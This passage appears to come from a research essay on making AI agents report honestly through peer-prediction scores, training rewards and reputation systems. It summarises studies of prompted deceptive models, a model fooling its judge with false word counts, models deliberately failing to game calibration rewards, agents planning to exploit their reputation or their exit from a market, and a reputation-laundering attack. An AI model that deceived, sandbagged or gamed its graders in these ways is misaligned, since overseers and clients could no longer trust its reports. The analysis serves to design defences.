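Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score could make a deceptive model truthful again. They collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects from existing tests and required written answers, even to questions that were originally multiple choice. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B participated, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

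Training a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers, each containing one with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer in each pair. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than the same training with grades from a model judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

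The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the training probably brought back answers that the deceptive model still knew and taught it little new. The researchers also fixed the pairs before this training began, so the model could not search for false answers that score well, as it could if it received a new score after every attempt.

### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

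In another set of experiments, the researchers did not train the models further and tested whether the score could identify deceptive answers. The participants in each run were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. The researchers told some copies to be honest and others to deceive. The experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. The larger the participants were relative to the expert, the better the scores predicted honesty, and the method still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Language models used as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

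Qiu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result. A weak expert relies much more on the source's answer than one that can solve the problem alone. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to the weak expert's forecast, and the source loses more points.

The trend is uneven, however. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B outscored the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, the honest copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won on only 44%. Even in the better case, the deceptive copy scored higher on one question in five, so a platform would need to average scores over many reviews before acting on them.

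Honesty is also easier to detect than correctness. Across participants of up to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. When a judge of 7 billion parameters graded the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. A platform with a trusted judge about as capable as its agents may therefore do better to have the judge grade the answers. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

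Most of the deceptive models were following a prompt that asked for false but convincing answers. A model that had learned to mislead people while training on human feedback showed the same trend. But none of these models was optimizing its peer prediction score, as a dishonest agent on a market would. The deceptive models were also small by 2026 standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-405B appeared only in a test of whether stronger models score higher.

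The scores also depended on the number of deceivers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored below the honest models, but deceivers scored above them once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two of the four participants deceived, and results were mixed when three did.

Models can judge each other informatively even without a reward. In the study by Margalit and colleagues, peer scores tracked accuracy about as well on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, as on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of 0.873. Both correlations compare the twelve models' averages, each taken over hundreds of answers. When a human rated 540 individual answers to questions the models had written themselves, the correlation with peer scores was lower, at 0.520. A platform that pays for each review is closer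 to this rating of individual answers. The study indicates roughly how much honest model judges can reveal, but it can't show whether payment would keep them honest.

### Rewards in training and rewards in the prompt

A reward can influence a language model in two ways. During training, an algorithm changes the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely, even if the model never reads about the reward. Once the model is running as an agent on a platform, its weights usually stay fixed, so a reward can affect its reports only if the model reads about it, works out which report would earn the highest reward and acts on that. Qiu and colleagues' training result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a platform announced the same score to its reviewers.

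In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose λ points, with λ between 1 and 100. A model that maximises its expected score should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% when λ is 100. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the questions and answered more than 10% wrongly.

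The same reward did change behaviour when the researchers used it in training. On logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained with λ = 0 gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With λ = 1 the rate fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With λ = 20 it declined everything. On mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut another model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while the share it declined rose to 34%. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on many penalties, stating the current one in each prompt, and it adjusted in the right direction but only weakly. A platform that varies its payments from job to job would need models that can make this adjustment.

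In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise found that announced penalties had almost no effect, even when they prompted models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. They then applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The model's stated confidence was evidently useful, though declining every question would have scored 0.

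Announced rewards may still work. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol almost stopped checking for dangers when its prompt gave a higher price for each check. That model is newer, and deciding whether to buy a check is a different task from admitting ignorance, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. It makes sense for a platform to test whether its own agents respond to a payment before relying on it.

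A third approach changes neither the weights nor the prompt. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether answers were correct. For each pair of judges, the method splits the tasks into two halves and counts the combinations of verdicts in a two-by-two table for each half. The reward is the product of the two tables' determinants. A judge that always approves produces a row of zeros in each table, which makes both determinants, and therefore the reward, zero. In the code example, the determinant of the table of probabilities is 0.103, the same excess of agreement over chance as in the matrix of Shnayder and colleagues.

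Over ten rounds, a formula outside the models then shifts each model's probabilities towards the verdicts that earn more. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the judges' majority vote was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. The weakest judge improved from 42.4% to 69.0%, and all three finished within a percentage point of one another. This looks like a good way of combining judgments, but the models never responded to an incentive, and an independent agent would have no reason to let a platform rewrite its reports. The proof that honest reporting earns the most assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful for models with similar training.

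### Training rewards for confidence, criticism and confession

Where correct answers are available, training can use a scoring rule directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and its confidence q. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining information from several texts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively.

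A scoring rule can reward deliberate failure if the model also controls the outcome it forecasts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. Under the logarithmic rule alone, an honest attempt scores −0.67 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero scores almost 0. Even with an extra point for a correct answer, the honest attempt averages −0.07. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, it averages 0.36 and deliberate failure scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with badly designed rewards learned to fail on purpose on some questions. It also derives the conditions under which a reward never encourages this. On the code platform, B can't break A's change by reviewing it, but A could break its own change to improve its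 score if the platform rewarded A for forecasting whether the change would work.

Rewarding a verdict also doesn't ensure that the reasons given for it are real. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. The grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it described errors that weren't there. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors existed and justified the score, and added its assessment to the grader's training. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also used a second model to reward a grader's analysis for agreeing with experts. Its final system accepts a proof only if all eight independent checks accept it. Similarly, if B rejects a bad change on a code platform for an invented reason, A can't fix the real fault.

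Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, trained three small models without using correct answers. The models answer in turn, and the last one sees the others' answers before giving its own. The method scores each earlier answer by how much it raises the probability of the final answer, much as Qiu and colleagues do. Accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points. Each model trains on its own answer, but the formula unexpectedly gives more weight to answers with low scores. Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting poor answers, yet training on an answer normally makes a model more likely to repeat it. The gains are therefore not evidence that rewarding predictive answers makes models more truthful.

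In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe training a model to follow each answer with a confession, a separate account of whether it complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating. They argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to get the confession reward. For example, a model may cheat on a hard programming task because it has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Showing how it cheated is much easier. As long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than a denial that fools the grader half the time.

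In one experiment, the same weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and it learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after them. The judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, but its accuracy on the confessions rose to nearly 100%. Models admitted deliberate violations more reliably than honest mistakes.

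The argument is weaker for a model that denies everything. An admission points to something specific that the grader can check, while checking a claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the whole task. Code reviews have the same asymmetry. If B rejects a change and supplies a failing test, the platform can run the test, but if B saw the fault and approved the change anyway, its review contains nothing to check.

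Models can sometimes be trained to be honest about themselves without a reward. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. When questioned later, the models also admitted to hidden objectives given in their instructions, even when told to keep them secret. No one has tested whether such training would make a model more honest about another agent's work. An agent's owner would also have to want this training. OpenAI's training doesn't penalize a model for what it confesses, but on an open market an agent that admits to poor work may lose its next job.

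## How a record of honesty raises future benefits

The prospect of future work can also encourage honesty, if agents with good reporting records get better jobs. The platform then has to turn past reports into a reputation score, and B has to lose more in future work by lying than it gains today.

### Turning reports into a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple rule that several later systems use. If g of an agent's reports turned out right and b turned out wrong, its score is

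(g + 1)/(g + b + 2).

The rule assumes that the agent has a fixed probability of being right and that, before any reports, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The score is the expected value of that probability, given the record so far. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven good reports and one bad report scores 0.8.

Forty good reports give an agent a score of 0.976. One bad report lowers it only to 0.953, whereas the same bad report lowers the score of a newcomer with two good reports from 0.75 to 0.60. The established agent would need 13 bad reports in a row to fall below 0.75. Such small drops are reasonable if the agent has a fixed probability of being right, because one error in 41 reports is weak evidence against it. But they also mean that an agent with a long record loses little of its score when it lies.

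### Letting old reports fade

The platform can reduce this cushion by giving old reports less weight. Before adding each new report, it multiplies both totals by a decay factor, say 0.9. A long run of good reports then brings g close to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the score close to 11/12, or 0.917. One bad report makes g = 9 and b = 1, which drops the score to 0.833, and the agent then needs 16 good reports to get back to 0.9. Three bad reports in a row take the score below 0.75.

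The drawback of this faster reaction is that decay limits how much evidence a score can contain, as ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone show in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. With a factor of 0.9, the limit is the equivalent of ten reports, so an agent with 4,000 honest reports scores almost the same as one with forty. With a factor of 0.5, a single failure after five successes lowers the score from 0.75 to just below 0.5. Hu and colleagues also discount old evidence, so the growing benefits of a "cumulative" record in their scheme would probably level off after a few dozen reports.

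Decay also makes honest mistakes count for more. With the error rates in the code example, an honest reviewer is right 87% of the time. Its score with decay averages 0.81 and typically varies from that by about 0.06 by chance. One wrong report in place of a right one lowers the score by 0.083, so a single lie is hard to distinguish from an honest mistake.

There is no established way to choose the factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues mention a suggestion of 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of reports over which the agent's behaviour stays the same. A factor of 0.9 would suit an agent whose behaviour stays the same for about ten reports. It is hard to guess m for a software agent, because its owner can replace its language model at any time.

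### When a lie pays

Let G be B's gain from one lie, p again the probability that the platform catches it, and L now only the stake B then loses. Good standing is worth v credits per round, starting with the next round. B values a credit next round at d credits now, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A low d may mean that B is impatient, or that it will probably leave the platform soon. If detection ends B's good standing for ever, B loses

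L + dv + d²v + d³v + … = L + dv/(1 − d).

B loses this amount with probability p, so honesty pays if

p(L + dv/(1 − d)) ≥ G.

If B lies undetected, it faces the same choice in the next round. So if one lie doesn't raise B's expected total benefit, repeated lying doesn't either.

Suppose that G = 5, v = 1, d = 0.9 and p = 0.5. Without a stake, B's expected loss is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, so lying pays. A stake of 2 raises the expected loss to 5.5, and honesty pays. The smallest sufficient stake is 1, but it rises quickly if the circumstances are less favourable:

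| Circumstances | Smallest stake that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| As above | 1 |
| B regains its good standing after 10 rounds | 4.1 |
| The platform also punishes 5% of honest reports by mistake | 7.1 |
| B will leave the platform after this job | 10 |
| The platform detects only 1% of lies | 491 |

Mistaken punishments have such a large effect partly because an honest agent has less reason to protect its good standing if it expects to lose it by accident.

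A stake can entirely replace future benefits as an incentive for honesty, as the case of the departing agent shows, but it ties up money until the truth about the report comes out. An agent must also lose its stake for submitting nothing, or it could avoid the penalty by withholding records that would expose it. Under Hu and colleagues' scheme, an agent loses its stake if it fails to submit its records or is caught in a violation, a penalty known as slashing.

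The calculation above assumes that a detected lie ends B's good standing, but under a score alone, the lie only lowers it. Suppose instead that B's score sets the number of credits it earns per round, so an agent with a perfect score earns 1. Compared with a good report, a detected lie then costs a newcomer with two good reports about 0.90 credits in discounted future earnings. An agent with forty good reports loses 0.18 credits without decay, and an agent with a long record loses about 0.39 with decay. These losses are all far below the 9 credits in the earlier calculation.

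A cut-off makes the penalty larger. If only agents with a score of at least 0.9 get the good jobs, an agent with a long record under decay loses them for 16 rounds after a lie, which costs it 7.3 credits. Without decay, an agent with forty good reports loses nothing, because its score stays above 0.9. But with decay, the honest reviewer that is right 87% of the time would score below 0.9 most of the time. The platform would have to set the cut-off lower, and dishonest agents could then tell a few lies and still get the good jobs. Places in coalitions work like a cut-off, since an agent either gets one or doesn't.

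### What a growing record changes

If the benefits of honesty grow as Hu and colleagues expect, v rises with the record. But G rises too, because a report from a trusted agent has more influence. Jøsang and Ismail's system includes this effect by discounting each report according to the reputation of the agent that made it. Under their formula, a favourable report from an agent with no record counts for nothing, one from an agent with two good outcomes counts as 0.40 of a full report, and one from an agent with forty counts as 0.93.

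If A has no record yet, the newcomer's approval raises A's score from 0.50 to 0.58, while the established agent's raises it to 0.66. A would presumably pay more for the established agent's approval. Suppose B's gain from a lie grows in proportion to the weight of its reports, from 5 credits to 11.6. With the same stake of 2, v must then rise from 1 to about 2.4 for B to do better by reporting honestly. If v only doubles, B becomes more likely to lie as it becomes more trusted.

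The probability of detection may fall as well. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system for markets of software agents in which reputation determines an agent's access to data and tools, how closely the platform checks its work and how large a stake it must post. An agent with an uncertain record must post a larger stake, while one with a well-supported record posts only the standard stake. Lighter checks and smaller stakes save effort and help good agents, but they also reduce p and L for the agents whose lies would do the most damage. In the example, if v had tripled to 3, honesty would be the better choice with p = 0.5 but not with p = 0.25.

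A longer record encourages honesty only if the value of good standing grows faster than the gain from abusing it. The scoring rule doesn't ensure this. A platform could help by requiring larger stakes for more valuable jobs, even from trusted agents.

### Credibility built to be spent

An agent may also build a record of honesty so that it can exploit that record later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser can't prove its motives just by stating them, so it becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives even a hostile adviser a reason to be helpful for a while, but at some point it can gain more by using its reputation to deceive.

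Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious shortly before paying.

The Beta rule cannot detect this plan. It treats an agent's probability of being right as fixed, but an agent waiting for a valuable opportunity changes its behaviour when the opportunity comes. Suppose one reviewer in ten is waiting and the rest are always honest. After forty good reports, both kinds have a score of 0.976, and the chance that a given reviewer is waiting is still one in ten.

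Honesty must therefore be the better choice on the most tempting job an agent can get, not just on an average one. With v = 1, d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and a stake of 2, B stays honest as long as a lie earns no more than 5.5 credits. If B can expect a job on which a lie earns 50, it can report honestly until then and lie on that job. Preventing this would take a stake of 91 for that job or a rule that keeps B away from such jobs. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that an agent can't build a high score from trivial ones. This makes it harder to build up a score before lying, but a patient agent can still do it.

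An agent that knows when it will leave has an especially good opportunity to be dishonest just before then, since it has no future work to lose. In the simulations of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), every language-model seller planned to exploit the end of its time on the market, though this figure doesn't measure how many did so.

### Why the incentive weakens over time

Even an agent without such a plan may gradually become less honest. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who meets a series of partners, each for one round. Applied to code review, their main example has these payoffs, with the reviewer's first:

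| | Client relies on the review | Client ignores the review |
|---|---|---|
| Honest review | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Dishonest review | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, the reviewer gets a higher payoff by being dishonest, whatever the client does. Clients know this and ignore the review, so both sides get 1. Now suppose clients think there is a small chance that the reviewer is the type that is always honest. They see only an imperfect signal of whether earlier reviews were honest, such as whether the program later failed. An ordinary reviewer, one that maximizes its own payoff, can then benefit from imitating the honest type. According to an earlier result by Fudenberg and Levine, a sufficiently patient reviewer can expect at the outset to average almost 2 per round.

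Cripps and colleagues prove that this benefit is temporary, because in every equilibrium clients eventually become certain that an ordinary reviewer is ordinary. This happens because the more convinced clients are, the less any single signal changes their minds. Suppose the honest type is wrong 13% of the time, and an ordinary reviewer that sometimes lies is wrong 30% of the time. One wrong report then lowers clients' confidence that B is the honest type from 99% to 97.7%, or from 50% to 30%.

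A reviewer with an excellent reputation therefore risks almost nothing by lying occasionally, so the risk doesn't deter any single lie. But the small losses add up and eventually destroy its reputation. At an error rate of 30%, clients' confidence in the reviewer would typically fall from 99% to 50% after about 50 reports.

The proof depends on clients seeing only noisy signals. If they could see every lie, a single lie would reveal the reviewer's type, and the reviewer could stay honest forever to avoid this. The proof also assumes that the type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations need some way to keep renewing the uncertainty about types.

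*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for an MIT course, describes several models in which continuing uncertainty about a worker or firm can sustain effort. In Holmström's model, employers estimate a worker's ability from past output. Each new result affects the estimate less as the record grows, so the worker's effort falls towards zero. If ability keeps changing, recent results stay informative and effort settles at a positive level. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, a firm with a long run of good results becomes "entrenched" and can safely stop trying. If new owners of unknown quality sometimes replace the old ones, high effort can continue, as long as its cost to the firm is low enough.

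These models add to the statistical argument for score decay. When owners can update their agents at any time, clients have good reason to keep checking, and a score that gives old reports less weight keeps the next report important.

Whether a firm with a high reputation keeps investing in its quality also depends on the kind of evidence clients get. Wolitzky describes a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which such a firm keeps investing if clients learn only from breakdowns that prove its quality is low, because it has the most to lose. It stops investing if they learn only from breakthroughs that prove its quality is high, because another breakthrough would add little.

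A program failing after B approved it doesn't prove that B lied. A log showing that B's own test had failed before the approval would come much closer to proof. The platform could therefore treat errors and proven lies differently, averaging errors into the score but removing an agent's good standing after a proven lie, however long its record.

### When concern for reputation distorts advice

The models so far assume that an agent behaves better when it has a reputation to protect, but *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a case in which it behaves worse.

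A car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and a mechanic can see which. A customer gains u from the right repair and loses a larger amount, w, from the wrong one. An honest mechanic has the same interests as the customer, but a few mechanics always replace the engine. Customers know which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not which ones were necessary.

After enough engine replacements in a row, customers will suspect the mechanic and stay away. An honest mechanic who is one replacement short of that point has a reason to do a tune-up even if the car needs a new engine. The mechanic loses w today instead of gaining u, but proves not to be one of the dishonest ones and can earn u from every later customer. Wolitzky shows that this pays if

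d ≥ (u + w)/(2u + w),

which is 0.75 when u = 1 and w = 2. Customers foresee the unnecessary tune-up and stop hiring the mechanic one replacement earlier. That makes the replacement before it the critical one, and the same reasoning applies again, back to the first customer. As the mechanic becomes more patient, the most that an honest mechanic can earn falls to zero, even if dishonest mechanics are rare.

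Reviewers could face the same problem. Suppose 5% of reviewers are saboteurs that reject every change, while honest reviewers reject 31%, as in the code example. After three rejections in a row, a reviewer has a 64% chance of being a saboteur. If clients see only the verdicts, an honest reviewer that finds a fourth faulty change has a reason to approve it. A higher d makes this false approval more attractive, whereas it made honest reports more attractive in the condition for honesty in repeated play.

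*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features that produce this result. Clients must be free to stay away, and any conduct that would attract them must carry some risk of making the agent look like a bad one. Telling clients how earlier advice turned out doesn't solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. Having enough agents who are honest regardless of the effect on their reputation can help. In Wolitzky's version, with u = 1 and w = 2, customers always hire the mechanic if more than a third of mechanics are like this. A small number of them makes little difference, because an honest mechanic still needs to prove they aren't a bad one.

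Ely and Välimäki also show that the loss can be avoided if all parties have long-term interests. A client that stays away after three rejections ignores how later clients would benefit from learning more about the reviewer. A platform that assigns reviewers itself could take that benefit into account and keep using the reviewer while somebody checks the rejections.

A reviewer may also distort its reports to look skilled. Wolitzky describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a financial adviser wants to appear well informed. If one investment is much more likely than another to be the right choice, recommending it makes the adviser look competent, so the adviser may recommend it even when the evidence favours the other. A reviewer on a platform where 90% of changes are sound would have a similar reason to approve a change, if clients judge the reviewer before they learn whether the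 change was sound.

### Records from another field

A reputation score also has to specify what the agent is good at. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record, called a reputation card, for each type of work. Each entry includes how thorough the verification was, since passing an automated scan is weaker evidence than passing an expert review.

Chishti and colleagues give the example of an agent that has done 500 debugging tasks, 92% of them successfully, and only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. A competitor has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and experts confirmed 85% of the audits. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent for an audit of a financial contract that handles $10 million, while separate cards for debugging and security audits would favour the competitor. The proposal seems sensible, but they haven't tested it,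 and they rank verification methods by strength without saying how much more one should count than another.

Separate cards also leave little evidence on each card. An agent that has done hundreds of jobs may have done only two or three of the kind a client needs. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied whether a platform should add evidence from related skills. They used performance records, in which a program checks whether each task succeeded. The same question arises for reporting records, such as whether a platform should use B's record on code to judge B's reviews of contracts.

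Their estimate of an agent's ability at skill k is

Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nⱼ oⱼ / Σⱼ Wₖⱼ nⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of tasks the agent has done in skill j, oⱼ is its average result on them, and Wₖⱼ is the weight of skill j as evidence about skill k. An agent's own record in skill k has a weight of 1. Related skills have a smaller weight, β, and unrelated ones have none. Suppose an agent averages 0.5 on four payment tasks and 0.9 on 20 tasks in a related skill, with β = 0.1. The estimate for payments is then (4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.9)/(4 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.63.

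Xia and Wang measure success by routing regret, the difference in true ability between the best available agent and the one the platform picks. In a simulation with very different agents and one task for each agent in each skill, borrowing evidence from related skills reduced average regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as direct evidence became plentiful. When skills were unrelated, borrowing at a fixed rate was slightly harmful.

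On real data, the benefit of treating skills separately was small. Xia and Wang used published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps. Picking the best agent for each app succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for always using the best overall agent. These agents ran on models from around 2024, had about 24 results per app and tended to be good at the same things. A market with more specialised agents and shorter records might benefit more, but Xia and Wang had no data from such a market.

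### Laundering a reputation

Borrowed evidence gives an attacker a cheap way into jobs it can't do. Suppose an agent has never used the phone app and has done B tasks in a simple note-taking app, all perfectly. The formula estimates its phone ability as

(β × B × 1)/(β × B) = 1.

β and the number of tasks cancel out, so one perfect note-taking task is enough. Xia and Wang call this reputation laundering. In their test, the platform gave the phone tasks to the incompetent agent, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. Checking that the record is authentic doesn't prevent this, because the note-taking result can be genuine.

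Xia and Wang tested several defences. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks has no effect, because the attacker needs only one. Capping the borrowed evidence didn't work either. Estimating the weights from data had prevented harm from unrelated skills in the simulation, but it failed here because honest agents that did well with notes also tended to do well with the phone, with a correlation of 0.86. The data therefore supported the borrowing that the attacker exploited. A detector identified every attacker without false alarms, but that helps only if the platform acts on the warning.

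The defence that worked was to refuse all borrowing for an agent with no direct evidence in the skill, which brought the regret caused by the attack back to 0. However, an attacker can satisfy this rule by trying one phone task and failing. With 64 perfect note-taking tasks, its estimate is then 6.4/(6.4 + 1), or 0.86, which was enough to win the phone tasks again. After two failures the estimate would be 0.76, and the attack no longer worked with up to 64 note-taking tasks. The rule therefore makes the attack harder but still possible. It also prevents an honest agent from using related experience to get its first job in a new skill, which is when that experience would be most useful.

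The weakness arises partly because the formula has no equivalent of the 1 and 2 that the Beta rule adds. An agent that succeeded at a single easy phone task would get a perfect estimate even without borrowing. With the extra terms, one borrowed note-taking result would give an estimate of 1.1/2.1, or 0.52, and an attacker would need more than 80 such results to overtake a competitor with a score of 0.9. Xia and Wang didn't test this change. It would not stop an attacker that can easily produce thousands of results, so a platform would probably want the rule against borrowing as well.

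Evidence of lying may carry over between fields better than evidence of skill. An agent that judges code well may know nothing about contracts, but one that knowingly approved faulty code might also knowingly approve a faulty contract. A platform could therefore count a proven lie against an agent in every field, but count a good record only in the field where the agent earned it. Attackers couldn't use this rule to inflate their own scores, but they would gain more from having a rival wrongly found to have lied.

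## Places in coalitions as a reward

Hu and colleagues' scheme rewards honest agents with easier access to coalitions. Suppose a job has two places. The platform, or an agent leading the job, ranks the candidates by reputation score and takes the top two. If each member earns 20 credits from the job and could earn 8 by working alone, a place is worth an extra 12 credits.

This reward most affects agents close to the cut-off. Suppose four candidates with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.60 compete for two places. If a few more accurate reports raise the third candidate's score to 0.91, it gets a place. The same reports would not change the result for the first or fourth candidate. The cut-off also depends on the other candidates, so the third could also get a place if the second's score fell below 0.89.

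Places in coalitions reward honest reports only if the ranking takes the reporting record into account. A leader who needs a programmer may care more about the performance record. Whether the other members want an honest reviewer depends on how the client pays the coalition. Suppose the coalition earns 20 credits for each change its reviewer approves and nothing for a rejected one. With the error rates in the code example, an honest reviewer approves 69% of changes, including faulty ones that make up 6% of all changes. A reviewer that approves everything also approves the 30% of changes that are faulty. Compared with that reviewer, the honest one earns the coalition 6.2 fewer credits per change on average but prevents faults in 24% of changes. The other members gain from its honesty only if each fault would later cost them more than about 26 credits.

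### Which partners agents prefer

Economists study such choices as hedonic games, in which each agent's preferences depend only on who is in its own group. They use several definitions of stability:

- A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone.
- It is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making a member of its new group worse off.
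- It is core-stable if no set of agents could all do better by forming a new group together.

If a coalition is likely to break up before the job is finished, a place in it is worth less as a reward.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language-model agents settle into stable groups. They repeatedly asked six agents, running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, whether they wanted to change groups. With a plain question, 41.8% of runs reached a division that no agent said it wanted to leave. This rose to 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and to 73.2% when the prompt told them to compare the groups' skills, expected results and coordination costs. The agents also became more likely to give the same answer when asked the same question again.

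These figures are based on the agents' stated preferences, which differ from the choices that would have earned them the most. In the paper's formula, a group's value is the average of its best scores in three skills, minus a coordination cost of 0.15k^1.3 for k members, and is split equally among the members. One of the GPT-4 agents would earn 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any pair. The other five would also earn much more alone, so the only Nash-stable division is for everyone to work alone. Yet in one run that the paper counts as stable, this GPT-4 agent joined a pair in which it would earn only 0.04 under the formula. The study assumes that agents report their preferences honestly.

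### Reputation and team selection in Avalon

There is some evidence that language-model agents give more coalition places to partners with good reputations. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of Avalon. In each game, three players are good and two are evil, and their roles are secret. A leader proposes two or three players for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. Evil players on the mission can secretly make it fail. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another, which they could read in later games.

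Ellawela measured reputation by counting favourable words, such as "trustworthy" and "straightforward", in the agents' notes from the first 20 games. In games 21 to 50, the two agents with the best reputations had 150 places on approved teams and the bottom two had 103. Leaders can choose themselves, but the top two still had 38% more places when Ellawela excluded these choices. The agents also referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions, so they evidently used their notes.

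This is still only a correlation, because the experiment did not assign reputations at random. All five agents ran on the same model and kept the same names throughout. If the model tended to favour the name Alice, for example, that could have produced both the praise and the extra places. Ellawela also ran games without memory, which could have tested this, but reported only which side won them. An agent's reputation also partly depended on which roles it happened to get. In the notes, Bob was called straightforward 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. Because the five agents shared one history, the 253 places are closer to one observation than to 253 independent ones.

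The reputations also reflected how straightforwardly agents played, whereas a code platform needs reputations that reflect how accurately agents judge others. In Avalon, a good reputation may even help a saboteur, and one agent warned the others that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Evil players let early missions succeed to gain trust before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 other five-player games with low effort.

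Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System*, simulated a conference in which language-model reviewers earned ratings for their reviews. The ratings made the chair's decisions more accurate, but the reviewers learned to exploit the rating system without putting more effort into reviewing.

### Rating rivals for the same places

A platform that relies on agents' ratings of one another has a more basic problem, because the agents may be competing for the same places. Suppose A, B, C and D apply for two places worth 12 credits each. Every agent rates the other three out of 10, and the two with the highest averages get in. All four know that A's work deserves a 9, C's an 8, B's a 7 and D's a 5. The table shows what happens if B gives C a 4 instead of an 8:

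| Candidate | Average if all are honest | Average if B marks C down |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| B | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If B rates C honestly, B loses a place and the 12 credits that come with it. C has the same reason to mark B down, and if everyone expects this, ratings may become worthless. If all four agents rate each other 0, they tie and the platform has to draw lots. No agent can then gain by rating a rival higher, since that would give the rival a place. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and it lowers the average quality of the chosen agents from 8.5 to 7.25.

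Ignoring agents' ratings of themselves doesn't solve this. As Margalit and colleagues point out, an agent's ratings of its competitors still affect its own rank.

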